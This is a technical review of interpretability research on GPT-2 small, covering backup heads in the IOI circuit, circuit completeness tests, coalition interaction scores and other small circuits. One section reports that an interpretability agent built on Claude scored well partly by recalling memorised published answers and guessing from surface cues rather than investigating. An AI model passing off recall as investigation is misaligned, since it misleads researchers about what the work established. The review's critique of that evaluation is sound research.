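An ordinary ablation can also be described as a dose that the experimenter has not chosen. Mean ablation is a dose of about 0 for the typical pair, but the dose falls outside the range from −1 to +1 on 8% of pairs for L9H9 and 40% for L9H6. A head's output is a vector, and its average need not lie on the line between its outputs on two particular prompts. When it doesn't, the dose describes only part of what the replacement changes.

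### The published backups, head by head

L11H6, with a slope of −0.058, is one of the seven heads that follow the dose law. Ahmad and colleagues list it as a backup name mover and credit Wang and colleagues for the classification, but Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit, which includes eight backups, doesn't contain it. Counting only heads from that circuit, six of nine follow the law. L11H6 may still be a backup, since it is on the second list that Gong and colleagues drew up.

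The table compares the eight heads on the original list. The second column gives the change that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured in each head's effect after removing all three name movers. The third gives the slope from the dose experiment, where a negative slope means the head contributes more as the signal weakens.

| Head | Change after removal | Dose slope | What the two results suggest |
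|---|---|---|---|
| L9H0 | +0.009 | Not tested | Contributes almost nothing in either state |
| L9H7 | +0.028 | Not tested | Works in parallel with the name movers |
| L10H1 | +0.017 | −0.004 | Works in parallel |
| L10H2 | +0.260 | −0.084 | Backup in both experiments |
| L10H6 | +0.097 | −0.012 | Partial backup after removal, flat under dosing |
| L10H10 | −0.015 | −0.018 | Works in parallel, with at most a slight response |
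| L11H2 | +0.596 | −0.127 | Opposes the answer, then supports it |
| L11H9 | +0.066 | −0.018 | Weak backup in both experiments |

The dose experiment leaves out L9H0 and L9H7 because they share a layer with the heads it changes.

L11H2 and L10H2 respond most in both experiments, but the changes after removal are three to five times what the slopes predict for a dose of 0. The dose experiment changed only two of the three name movers and kept both names in the prompt, so its slopes should predict smaller changes.

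The results differ most clearly for L10H6. Its direct contribution tripled in Gong and colleagues' experiment, which replaced the name movers' outputs with zero. The third name mover, L10H0, can't explain this increase after the full removal, because it is in the same layer as L10H6. The difference in replacements is a more likely explanation, because the dose experiment kept whatever the name movers' outputs have in common across the two prompts. If L10H6 responds to that common part, both results are correct, and L10H6 should show a clear slope if the dose experiment is repeated with the outputs scaled down towards zero.

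## Testing the whole set of heads

The tests so far concern heads that an investigator already suspects of depending on one another. They don't show whether the list of 26 heads leaves anything out, or whether every head on it belongs there. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a whole circuit. Their own circuit did well on two and failed the hardest test of the third.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

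Let M be the full model and C the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference on IOI prompts when every head outside C outputs its average over ABC prompts. A backslash means "without".

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|, which should be small

incompleteness(K) = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|, which should be small for every set K of heads in C

minimality(v, K) = |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|, which should be large for at least one K that does not contain the head v

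If K is empty, incompleteness equals the faithfulness gap, so a complete circuit is also faithful. But a faithful circuit can be incomplete. With the asymmetric pair from the four-run test, the model scores 3.0 intact, 2.4 without A, 3.0 without its backup B and 1.0 without either. A circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful, because the score is 3.0 with or without B. Removing A lowers the circuit's score to 1.0 but the full model's only to 2.4, because the full model still has B. The incompleteness is therefore 1.4, and adding B to the circuit reduces it to zero.

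B must also pass the minimality test. If no other head has been removed (K is empty), removing B changes nothing, so B looks superfluous. If A has already been removed (K = {A}), removing B lowers the score by 1.4. In a group of three heads of which any one suffices, each head shows its effect only when the other two are gone, so each needs its own K. For a jointly necessary pair, K must leave out the partner of the head being tested, because removing either head lowers the score as much as removing both.

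Completeness is much harder to establish than minimality because it must hold for every subset K of the 26 heads. There are about 67 million such subsets, and any one of them could refute it. Minimality requires only one favourable K for each head, out of about 34 million.

### How the 26 heads scored

The faithfulness gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. To test completeness, Wang and colleagues chose the set K at random, then by whole classes of heads, and finally by greedy search. The random sets and the classes all gave small incompleteness scores, but the greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference.

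At each step, the search drew ten of the circuit's remaining heads at random and added one of them to K. The paper describes this as maximising incompleteness, but the algorithm it prints picks the head whose removal changes the circuit's own score most. Wang and colleagues ran the search ten times and kept the sets with the highest incompleteness. They published four:

- L9H9, L9H6, L5H8, L5H5, L2H2
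- L9H9, L11H10, L10H7, L8H6, L5H8, L4H11
- L10H7, L5H5, L2H2, L4H11
- L9H9, L11H10, L10H7, L11H2, L3H0, L5H8, L2H2

Wang and colleagues found these sets hard to interpret because each mixes heads from different classes. But every set contains at least one induction head and at least one previous token head, so removing any of the sets damages the induction route. L5H8 and L2H2 each appear in three of the four sets, although removing either head alone from the intact model has little effect. Perhaps heads outside the circuit can also detect a repeated name once this route is weakened. Removing one of these sets and repeating the path patching into the S-Inhibition heads would test that, just as removing the name movers revealed the backup name movers.

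Wang and colleagues also built a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads and only two heads each from the induction and duplicate token classes. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit, which has twice as many heads. The small circuit leaves out both heads that raise the score and heads that lower it, so some of the omissions may cancel out. When random sets or whole classes of heads were removed, however, the full model did much better than the small circuit. Under the greedy search, the two circuits did about equally badly. The full circuit's extra heads therefore fix the failures that an investigator would think to look for, but not the worst ones.

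All 26 heads passed the minimality test. Wang and colleagues reported that each scored at least 1% of the original logit difference. The table shows some of the sets needed for the test.

| Head tested | Heads already removed | Score before → after | Change as a share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H6 | L9H9, L10H0 | 1.91 → 2.11 | 6% |
| L10H6 | Name movers, L10H10 | 1.88 → 1.65 | 6% |
| L5H9 | L10H7, L11H10 | 4.07 → 3.33 | 21% |
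| L5H8 | L10H7, L11H10 | 4.07 → 3.83 | 7% |
| L9H0 | Name movers and negative heads | 0.45 → 0.41 | 1% |

A head can pass without helping, because the criterion uses the absolute change. L9H6 passes although removing it here improved the score. A change of 0.04 under one hand-picked condition is also weak evidence that L9H0 belongs in the circuit, especially since the head contributed almost nothing in the later experiments on backups.

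The same series of scores provides a four-run test of the two negative name movers. The circuit scored 2.62 intact, 3.27 without L10H7, 3.13 without L11H10 and 4.07 without either, which gives a cross-interaction of −0.29. Because these heads oppose the answer, the negative value means that each lowers the score more when the other is gone, so they partly cover for each other in suppressing the name. This fits the evidence that L10H7 masks the response of L11H10. For heads that help, a negative value would instead suggest joint necessity.

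The starting score of 2.62 is a reason for caution, because the same paper's faithfulness gap of 0.46 implies that the intact circuit scores 3.10. These two measurements of the same circuit differ by about half a point.

### Adding the heads that grew

*Conditional Co-Ablation* returns to completeness with a single removed set, the three name movers (S). It compares how far the score falls in the circuit and in the full model:

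r(C) = F(C) − F(C \ S)

D(C) = |r(M) − r(C)|

This test is narrower than the one Wang and colleagues proposed because it uses one K instead of every possible K. It also compares drops in score rather than final scores, so a circuit could have a large faithfulness gap and still get a perfect D of zero.

| Circuit | D |
|---|---|
| Without the backups | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads added | 0.50 |
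| Published circuit, with its eight backups | 0.30 |
| With the top eight heads by growth added | 0.24 |
| With the top eight by effect after the removal added | 0.18 |

The 2022 figures give a similar result for the published circuit. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.51 in the circuit and by about 5% of 3.56, or 0.18, in the full model, so D is about 0.33.

Some heads had larger effects after the name movers were removed. Adding those heads to the circuit halves the incompleteness, while adding random heads doesn't reduce it. The improvement over the published circuit is modest, since the values for both circuits vary by about 0.03 to 0.04 across four sets of prompts.

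The last row shows that a low D is not enough to identify backups. The heads with the largest effects after the removal had the best score, although only one of the eight is a published backup. These heads also seem to have a more general role. Removing them together with the name movers shifted the model's predictions on unrelated text by a KL divergence of 0.47, compared with 0.14 for the heads chosen by growth. Adding generally important heads can evidently make a circuit's score fall by the right amount even when most of those heads are not known backups. Gong and colleagues accept that matching the size of the response and finding the right heads are separate criteria.

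### Removing all 144 heads does less damage

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing every head in the model did less damage than removing only the 26 in the circuit, though one would expect it to do at least as much. They tested this on 1,000 pairs of prompts, replacing each removed head's output at every position with its output on the matching ABC prompt.

| Heads removed | Damage |
|---|---|
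| The 118 outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

On 860 of the 1,000 pairs, removing only the circuit did more damage than removing everything, so a few extreme prompts can't explain the average. Shi and colleagues had earlier observed something similar when removing connections instead of heads.

The word at END is the same in both prompts, and only attention heads move information between positions. When all 144 heads take their outputs from the ABC prompt, the model therefore makes exactly the prediction it makes for that prompt. The ABC prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the logit difference should average about zero. The value of 3.68 for all 144 heads is thus the intact model's whole preference for the right name, close to the 3.56 measured earlier.

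Removing the circuit alone takes away 4.75, about 1.07 more than the model had. The score becomes negative, so the other 118 heads must be pushing towards the wrong name. Treating the circuit and the outside heads as the two members of a four-run test gives

cross-interaction = 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44 = −2.51

or −2.52 before rounding. With the circuit intact, removing the outside heads lowers the score by 1.44. With the circuit gone, removing them raises it by 1.08. The interaction is the difference between these effects: 1.44 of lost help plus 1.08 of new harm.

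If the outside heads merely had no effect without the circuit, the interaction would be −1.44. The additional harm may arise because "John" appears twice in the sentence, so heads that make earlier words more likely favour that name unless the circuit counteracts them. Removing the outside heads in smaller groups, with the circuit already removed, would show which of them do this.

Whether a circuit counts as complete depends heavily on the definition of completeness. Chen and colleagues count a circuit as complete if the model loses the behaviour without it. The 26 heads easily meet that standard, since removing them does 129% of the damage of removing every head, but the same circuit failed the greedy searches by a wide margin. A score above 100% means that the remaining heads work against the correct answer.

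Faithfulness looks worse here than in the original 2022 paper. Replacing the heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 from about 3.68, so the circuit alone keeps around 61% of it, compared with 87% in the original. Miller and colleagues had found that resampling and removing heads at every position each lower this score, and the new experiment does both.

### Every subset of ten heads

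A group of heads can interact in ways that no test of pairs reveals, and only testing every subset is sure to find these interactions. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) tested every subset of ten heads from the IOI circuit: three name movers, the four S-Inhibition heads, and one head each from the induction, duplicate token and previous token classes.

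Ten heads have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, or coalitions. For each coalition, they kept its heads running normally, replaced the rest of the ten with average outputs, and measured the logit difference. Each head can join 512 coalitions of the other nine, and its gain is the amount by which the logit difference rises when it joins. Three gains then define its scores:

unique = lowest gain

redundant = gain when the other nine are all missing − lowest gain

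synergistic = highest gain − gain when the other nine are all missing

The three scores add up to the highest gain. The invented pairs from the four-run test show how they work:

| Case | Gain with the other head missing | Gain with it present | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head suffices | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Both heads needed | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
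| Additive | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

#### Why pairs are not enough

Aghilar and colleagues show why the whole set needs testing with a small example. Three switches are each on or off at random, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are on. Knowing only one or two switches tells you nothing about the output, because an unknown switch can still reverse it. If the unknown switches are filled in with random values, the average squared error stays at 0.5 until all three are known, then drops to zero.

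When the third switch is unknown, the error is 0.5 whether we know neither of the other two switches, either one, or both, so the pair shows no interaction. When the third switch is known, the errors are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the pair shows an interaction of 0.5. A single score for the pair has to cover both cases. Some standard indices assign each interaction only to the group that produces it, and give zero for every pair. Others spread the three-way effect over the pairs, and give values of up to 0.25, positive or negative. By contrast, the coalition scores are 0 for unique, 0 for redundant and 0.5 for synergistic. Aghilar and colleagues note that their proof covers this kind of example and isn't a general impossibility result.

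The same problem arises whether heads are restored or removed. If three heads are all needed, restoring two of them in a model without the third has no effect. Removing two from the intact model also has no effect when any one of the three is enough. For example, L11H2 barely responds to losing L9H9 alone.

However, the coalition scores don't identify a head's partners. Each switch would also score 0.5 for synergy if it depended on one other switch instead of two. To distinguish the cases, one has to check the 1,024 results to see which coalitions produce the highest gain.

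#### What the scores say about IOI

| Head | Lowest gain | Gain with the other nine missing | Highest gain | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | −0.27 | −0.05 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| L10H0 | −0.25 | −0.24 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| L9H6 | −1.21 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 1.37 | 0.04 |
| L7H3 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| L7H9 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 1.13 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| L8H6 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.82 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
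| L8H10 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 1.27 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

Path patching in the intact model had already identified both L9H9 and L10H0 in 2022, so Aghilar and colleagues overstate their finding when they present these heads as almost invisible to ordinary patching. The gain they equate with patching comes from a model missing the other nine heads, including all four S-Inhibition heads. Without S-Inhibition heads, a name mover lacks the information needed to select the right name, so the standard account predicts a gain near zero.

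When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used denoising to restore L9H9 alone in a run on the ABC prompt, the logit difference rose by 2.58, more than for any other head. They inserted an output that L9H9 had computed with the S-Inhibition heads' help. In the coalition test, L9H9 must compute its output without that help, and its gain is −0.05. The synergy score therefore reflects L9H9's dependence on earlier heads. The small damage (0.29) from removing L9H9 from the intact model reflects its redundancy with other heads that write the name.

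The redundancy score is flawed because it counts the harm a head does as redundancy. A substitute can only reduce a head's gain to zero. L9H6 starts with a gain of 0.15 when the other nine heads are missing, so substitution can explain at most 0.15 of its redundancy score of 1.37. The remaining 1.21 reflects coalitions in which the head does harm. L9H9 starts with a negative gain, so substitution can't explain any of its score of 0.22. Aghilar and colleagues link L9H6's negative gain to a known role as a backup or opposing head, but Wang and colleagues classed it as a main name mover.

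The results are simplest for the S-Inhibition heads. All four have a positive lowest gain, so each one helps in all 512 coalitions. Their high synergy scores fit the evidence that they depend on earlier heads for information about which name is repeated.

It is less clear whether the four heads depend on one another. For each pair of heads, Aghilar and colleagues also recorded the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy in any coalition drawn from the other eight. Within the S-Inhibition group, synergy averaged 0.20 and redundancy 0.04. The main text describes this as mild cooperation, but the captions describe pairs within a class as mostly redundant. In a second analysis with 26 heads, synergy averaged 0.15 and redundancy was slightly higher, at 0.16. Taking the strongest value across many coalitions also picks up chance variation and one-off effects. The safest reading is that the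 four heads are close to additive, as the earlier class-by-class scores suggested.

The earlier tests left open whether the duplicate token route and the induction route can replace each other. L3H0, in the duplicate token route, and L5H5, in the induction route, had a redundancy of 0.23 and no synergy in any coalition. This is evidence against strong joint dependence between the two routes, at least while the other heads in both are still running.

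#### How far to trust the numbers

The averages that replaced missing heads came from only 30 ABC sentences, and the logit difference came from 30 IOI prompts in each of five runs. Most scores varied by no more than 0.03 between runs. But if all five runs used the same 30 ABC sentences, that small variation doesn't show whether the averages were accurate. Miller and colleagues found that using more ABC sentences steadily changed this circuit's faithfulness score, so the test would be worth repeating with a larger set.

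The choice of heads matters even more. Going from ten heads to 26 raised the synergy of L9H9 from 0.59 to 2.56 and reduced L8H6's gain when all the others were missing from 0.47 to 0.02. The larger set differs slightly from the published circuit. It includes L5H6, L11H3 and L11H6 instead of L9H7, L11H9 and L10H2, the last of which is one of the clearest backups.

The larger analysis also cannot have covered every subset. The ten-head experiment took about 21 minutes on one processor, and at that rate, testing all the subsets of 26 heads would take more than two and a half years. Aghilar and colleagues note that sampling makes the unique score too high, because the sample may miss the coalition with the lowest gain.

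### What automated searches miss

Most researchers now look for circuits with algorithms that score heads or connections automatically. Chen and colleagues sort these algorithms into three types:

- Greedy searches test connections in turn and delete those whose removal changes little. ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), by Conmy and colleagues, is the best-known example.
- Linear estimates use gradients to approximate every connection's effect at once. Attribution patching (AtP) is the basic version.
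- Learned masks give each connection an adjustable weight and train the weights to keep the output while using few connections.

With noising, learned masks find only part of a redundant group, just as the greedy searches described earlier do, and linear estimates miss the group entirely. Chen and colleagues conclude that no noising method guarantees a complete circuit.

Some newer methods are meant to improve on plain gradients. AtP* includes a correction for cases in which a component's direct and indirect effects cancel, and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted prompt and the normal one. Averaging should help in simple cases such as Chen and colleagues' OR gate, where the receiver computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and x is the number of active heads. With both heads active, the slope is zero, so a plain gradient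 gives neither head any credit. If both outputs rise together from 0 to 1, the slope is 1 for the first half of the rise and 0 for the second, so averaging gives each head a credit of 0.5.

This advantage did not hold for the real backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, EAP-IG ranked the eight published backups with an AUC of 0.581, lower than plain attribution patching (0.650) and AtP* (0.665). This may be because no input between the two prompts removes the name movers while leaving the rest of the sentence's information intact.

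AtP* looks even worse on average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking. It scored 0.098, while a random ranking of 141 heads with eight backups would score about 0.06. Ranking by growth scored 0.557. These methods are limited mainly because they examine only the intact model.

Chen and colleagues' own method combines a noising circuit with a denoising one, and can be added to any of the three types of search. In their experiments, OR connections typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND connections often joined paths with different functions that were all needed. The method clearly improves on noising alone because it can at least detect both kinds of dependence.

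A search that combines noising and denoising may still not identify the heads that stand in for the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all 144 heads in both directions. The four backups that resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th with denoising, but between 15th and 128th with noising. A combined search would therefore pick them up, but three of the four hardly respond when the name movers are removed. L10H2 does respond, but its noising and denoising effects differ by only 0.07, so comparing them reveals little about its role.

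Redundancy also makes automated results less stable. When either of two heads suffices, the order of testing determines which one a greedy search keeps. When a gradient ranking has room for one more head, a new sample of prompts may change which head is included by reversing two small values such as 0.09 and 0.11. Chen and colleagues attribute changes in circuits from run to run to incompleteness, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues among those who have found that circuit evaluations vary with the sample of data. If two searches return the same circuit except that one includes L10H6 and the other L10H10, those two heads are good candidates for a four-run test.

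### Can an agent be tested on a published circuit?

Some researchers have begun using language models to plan and run experiments for this work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on six circuit studies, two of them on IOI. The agent received a list of components and 20 prompts, and could examine attention patterns, patch activations and project internal states onto the vocabulary. It used about 14 tool calls per component to propose and test explanations. Another model, GPT-5, then judged whether these explanations matched the published ones.

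The agent's results looked competitive with those of human experts, but the study found evidence that Claude had memorised the published findings for at least one of the six tasks and could guess others from superficial cues. IOI in GPT-2 small is an obvious candidate for memorisation, because its 26 heads and their roles appear in many papers and it is the most common benchmark for methods that locate components. If a model can recite that L9H9 is a name mover, reporting this after a few experiments is no evidence that it can interpret a network. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments did about as well as the agent, so a high score is weak evidence of a good investigation.

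The benchmark is also a poor test of the questions in this report. Its version of the IOI circuit has 18 heads in six classes, which matches the published circuit without its eight backup heads. The agent analyzes each component separately, then groups the descriptions without further experiments. It could get a perfect score without removing two heads together.

The published answers may be wrong. Researchers labelled L2H6 a previous token head in the IOI circuit of another model, Pythia-160M, but on 150 passages of ordinary text it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the label.

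A harder test would use a model whose circuit nobody has published, such as one of the five other models with GPT-2 small's architecture that He and colleagues studied. Their smallest sufficient sets have two heads instead of GPT-2 small's three, so repeating the familiar list would give the wrong answer.

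## Other circuits in GPT-2 small

Researchers have traced several other behaviours of GPT-2 small to small groups of heads, and many of these heads also belong to the IOI circuit.

| Behaviour | Heads | Shared with the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-than: continuing a span of years with a later year | L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H10, L8H8, L8H11, L9H1 | L5H5, L6H9 |
| Acronyms: continuing "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (" with "WVZ" | L1H0, L2H2, L4H11, L5H8, L8H11, L9H9, L10H10, L11H4 | L2H2, L4H11, L5H8, L9H9, L10H10 |
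| Induction: continuing text that repeats | L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2, L7H10 | L5H5, L6H9 |

Four of the five induction heads are also part of the greater-than circuit. But two heads that are redundant on one task need not be redundant on another, so each circuit needs its own tests in which heads are removed together. The published removals give the most evidence about induction. For greater-than and acronyms, they show that the listed heads are enough as a group, but give much less evidence about how those heads depend on one another.

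### Greater-than

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small puts most of its probability on numbers above 32. The main score in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* is

probability difference = total probability of years after the start year − total probability of the other years

The intact model averages 81.7%. In the corrupted prompt, the last two digits of the start year are 01, so a component that normally favours years after 32 favours years after 01 instead.

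Path patching back from the logits showed that MLPs 8 to 11 have the largest direct effect on the answer. MLP 9 relies on L9H1, and MLP 8 relies on the other six heads. The heads attend from the last token to the "32" and write that number into the residual stream.

| Components that receive the 01 prompt | Probability difference |
|---|---|
| None | 81.7% |
| Everything outside the circuit | 72.7% |
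| The circuit (seven heads and four MLPs) | −36.6% |

The score is probably negative because the model now behaves as if the war began in year 01. It favours the years soon after 01, most of which come before the real start year.

These runs change all the heads and MLPs of the circuit at once, so they can't show how the heads relate to one another. A further experiment tested other circuits of similar size and location. Performance was very low if the alternative circuit contained none of the original heads or none of the original MLPs. If at least one complete path remained, each additional original component improved performance. The heads as a group and the MLPs as a group are therefore jointly necessary. The gradual improvement is more consistent with additive contributions from the heads than with a strict AND or OR gate, but this is weak evidence because the result pools heads with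 MLPs, and the MLPs mattered most.

There are also reasons to suspect some redundancy. The researchers searched for the circuit by patching one component at a time in an otherwise intact model, which can miss a head if another component can do its job. When they erased all linearly readable information about the start year from the heads' outputs, the probability difference fell only to 64.7%. Either the heads also carry the year in a form that the erasure doesn't remove, or the MLPs get it from somewhere else.

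L5H1 and L5H5 would make a good first pair for a four-run test. They are in the same layer, so removing one cannot change the other's output, and both provide input to MLP 8. The probability difference is a poor measure here because the intact model scores close to the maximum of 100%, where additive heads can look redundant. The logarithm of the ratio between the two total probabilities would avoid this problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' four-run tests on this task, described earlier, covered the first four MLPs, not these heads.

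### Acronyms

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, studied how the model completes three-letter acronyms. They built 800 prompts from unlikely combinations of nouns, so that the model could not have memorised the answers. Their score is the logit of the correct letter minus the highest logit among the other capital letters. The intact model averages 2.22.

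Four heads, L8H11, L9H9, L10H10 and L11H4, account for most of the circuit's performance. García-Carrasco and colleagues call them letter movers because they attend to the first letter of the next word and copy it to the output. In the IOI circuit, L9H9 is a name mover and L10H10 is one of the published backup name movers.

To test whether eight heads are enough, García-Carrasco and colleagues replaced every head's output with its average over the 800 prompts, then restored the eight heads one after another. With no heads restored, the score was negative. Restoring L8H11 alone raised the score for the third letter from about −1 to about 2, and restoring all eight returned the score to the model's normal level or slightly above it.

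L8H11 can therefore contribute without the other letter movers, so it isn't jointly necessary with them, but it could still be redundant with them. If removing only L8H11 from the intact model lowered the third-letter score by much less than 3, the other heads would be making up for part of its contribution. The comparison has to use the same averages in both directions.

The study also proposes that the model has two redundant ways to find its place in the acronym. It can use the letter it has just written or the preceding word. Heads L1H0, L2H2 and L4H11 carry information from one word's first letter to the next word's first letter. L5H8, L8H11 and L10H10 then bring this information to the position where the model predicts the next letter.

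García-Carrasco and colleagues changed the earlier words and the earlier letters separately. Patching in activations from prompts with different letters did considerable damage, and changing the words did less. If either the words or the letters were enough on their own, changing only one should do little damage, so the words can't fully replace the letters. Alternatively, the model may compare the letters with the words, in which case changing either one would create a mismatch.

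Changing both the words and the letters would help decide between these explanations. For the third letter of "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", the four prompts would be the original, one with two new words, one with two new letters, and "The Ego Icy Lender (BJ", which has both changes. If the routes are redundant, making both changes should hurt the prediction more than the two separate changes added together. If the model needs the letters to match the words, making both should hurt it little more than either change alone.

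The study did use a four-run design for another question, where the letter movers get information about word order. It could come from the learned position vectors or from attention to the start-of-text token. Later tokens tend to attend less to that token, so the amount of attention indicates a token's approximate position. García-Carrasco and colleagues exchanged each signal between the first and third words, separately and together. Exchanging the position vectors barely changed where L8H11 attended. Exchanging the attention to the start-of-text token had a large effect, especially on the first letter, and accounted for most of the change when they exchanged both. The position vectors therefore do not substitute for the attention signal.

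### Induction on repeated text

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, reports enough group removals to run two four-run tests on induction. (This is not the Wang who led the IOI study.) The prompts contain 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. Random tokens are unpredictable the first time, so any improvement on the second block must come from copying:

induction gain = average loss on the first block − average loss on the second block

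In GPT-2 small the two losses are 12.61 and 0.21, a gain of 12.40. Wang identified the five heads that attend most strongly to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Replacing their outputs with averages removed 60.8% of the gain.

Wang then removed a larger group, chosen from the model's weights alone. For an earlier head with write matrix W and a later head with read matrix R, the strength of their connection is

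C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is high when the later head reads from the directions that the earlier head writes to. Wang kept the 1,051 strongest of 28,512 possible connections, judged against others of the same kind and distance, and used a standard algorithm to divide the heads into communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads, the previous token head L4H11, and the name movers L9H6 and L9H9.

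| Heads removed | Number of heads | Induction gain destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| L4H11 | 1 | 1.9% |
| The other heads in the community | 24 | 13.5% |
| L4H11 and those 24 heads | 25 | 72.9% |
| The whole community | 30 | 94.7% |

Random sets of 30 heads, matched by layer, destroyed a median of 1.9%.

The two cross-interactions have opposite signs:

L4H11 with the other 24 heads: 72.9 − 1.9 − 13.5 = +57.5 points

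The five induction heads with the other 25 heads: 94.7 − 60.8 − 72.9 = −39.0 points

The effect of removing L4H11 is among the clearest signs of redundancy in GPT-2 small. Removing it does almost nothing while the other 24 heads are present, but causes a drop of 59.4 points when they are gone. Presumably, some of these heads can also move information about the previous token to the current position. Removing L4H11 together with each of the 24 in turn would be a good way to start looking for them, although removing a pair would still have little effect if several heads can each replace L4H11.

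Wang interprets the non-additive results as redundancy, but the second cross-interaction suggests that the 25 heads mainly supply the induction heads, since they matter less once the induction heads are gone. However, a floor in the measure could produce most of this result. If the two groups were independent, removing both would destroy 133.7% of the gain, but the gain can't fall far below zero. A cap at 100% would by itself give a cross-interaction of −33.7 points. A better test would be to remove the 25 heads while freezing the five induction heads at their normal outputs. If most of the damage disappeared, that would show that the 25 heads act by supplying the five.

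Removing the five clearest induction heads did not abolish copying in any of the six models tested. It destroyed from 3.6% of the gain in GPT-2 large to 63.7% in GPT-Neo-125M, where removing random sets of 32 heads also did severe damage. In GPT-2 medium, removing the five heads destroyed only 4.7% of the gain, removing the rest of their community destroyed 75.4%, and removing all of them together destroyed 93.4%. The cross-interaction, which is the combined loss minus the sum of the two separate losses, is +13.3 points, so the five heads are partly redundant with the rest of their community in that model.

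"Never abolished" refers only to the gain. In GPT-2 small, removing the five heads raised the loss on the second block from 0.21 to 7.65, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token from 81% to about 0.05%. That is still well above the 0.002% of a uniform guess, but the model may rarely copy a token correctly. Reporting the share of tokens copied correctly would show how much usable copying remains.

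### When the prompt changes

All of these circuits come from narrow sets of prompts. On IOI, even changing only the corrupted prompt changes which heads appear to matter, as happened with the induction heads.

Repeating both names in the normal prompt is a harder test. As described earlier, GPT-2 small still usually prefers the correct name in such sentences, but by a smaller margin. The S-Inhibition heads might explain both results. If they still attend mainly to the second "John", they will keep steering the name movers away from the first "John". If some of their attention moves to the second "Mary", they will also steer the name movers away from "Mary", the correct answer. Measuring their attention on these sentences would test this. Repeating the pairwise removals would then show whether the S-Inhibition heads still depend on the same duplicate token and induction heads.

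For greater-than, the researchers did run the original circuit on new prompts, with everything outside it corrupted.

| Prompt | Performance kept by the original circuit |
|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | 98.8% |
| "The price of that [luxury good] ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17" | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | 67.8% |

For the list of years, adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised the figure to 90.3%. These two heads could be backups that the original search missed, or they could contribute only when the prompt is a list. One could test this by removing the seven original heads on the original prompt and checking whether the two extra heads matter more.

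The circuit also operates on some prompts where it gives the wrong answer. After "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the model should predict an earlier year, but the same heads and MLPs make it predict a later one. For "17YY is smaller than 17", the circuit would have given a right answer, but the model uses other components and repeats YY.

### An exercise: do five pronoun heads act together?

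A small study posted on a forum in 2026 looked at which pronoun GPT-2 small predicts after prompts such as "Alice gave Bob the book because". It counts the grammatical subject's pronoun, here "she", as correct and scores the model by that pronoun's logit minus the other's. Its main claim is that setting five heads to zero reverses the model's preference.

| Heads set to zero | Logit difference | Damage |
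|---|---|---|
| None | +0.107 | |
| L7H3 and L9H5 | +0.023 | 0.084 |
| L4H11 and L7H1 | +0.082 | 0.025 |
| Those four and L8H3 | −0.038 | 0.145 |

The reversal is tiny. On average, the intact model makes the "correct" pronoun about 1.11 times as likely as the other, and removing the five heads lowers that ratio to about 0.96. The averages come from only 20 prompts, with no measure of spread, and the study did not remove random sets of five heads for comparison. Setting the heads to zero may also have exaggerated the damage. The definition of a correct answer is doubtful too, because the prompt stops at "because", and "he needed it" would be a good continuation.

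Taken at face value, the numbers still rule out the two simplest cases. If all five heads were jointly necessary, removing any two would do the full damage of 0.145, but removing L4H11 and L7H1 does only 0.025. If any one head were enough, removing two would do almost nothing, but removing L7H3 and L9H5 does more than half the full damage.

The damage from the two pairs adds up to 0.109, which leaves 0.036 unexplained. That could be the separate effect of L8H3, an interaction between the heads, or both. Two more runs would narrow this down, one removing only L8H3 and one removing only the other four heads. If removing those four causes 0.109 damage and removing L8H3 causes 0.036, the effects of the three groups look additive.

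The heads within a pair could still depend on each other. Five heads have only 32 subsets, so it is sensible to test every subset on the 20 short prompts. Removing either L7H3 or L9H5 alone will do about 0.084 damage if the two are jointly necessary, and almost none if they are redundant.

Even testing every subset of the shortlisted heads would leave out the rest of the model's heads. The study chose the shortlist by restoring one head at a time in a run on the corrupted prompt, which tends to miss heads that have an effect only in combination with another. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.603 between noising and denoising effects on a related gender-bias task. Ranking all 144 heads by noising as well would therefore be a useful first step.

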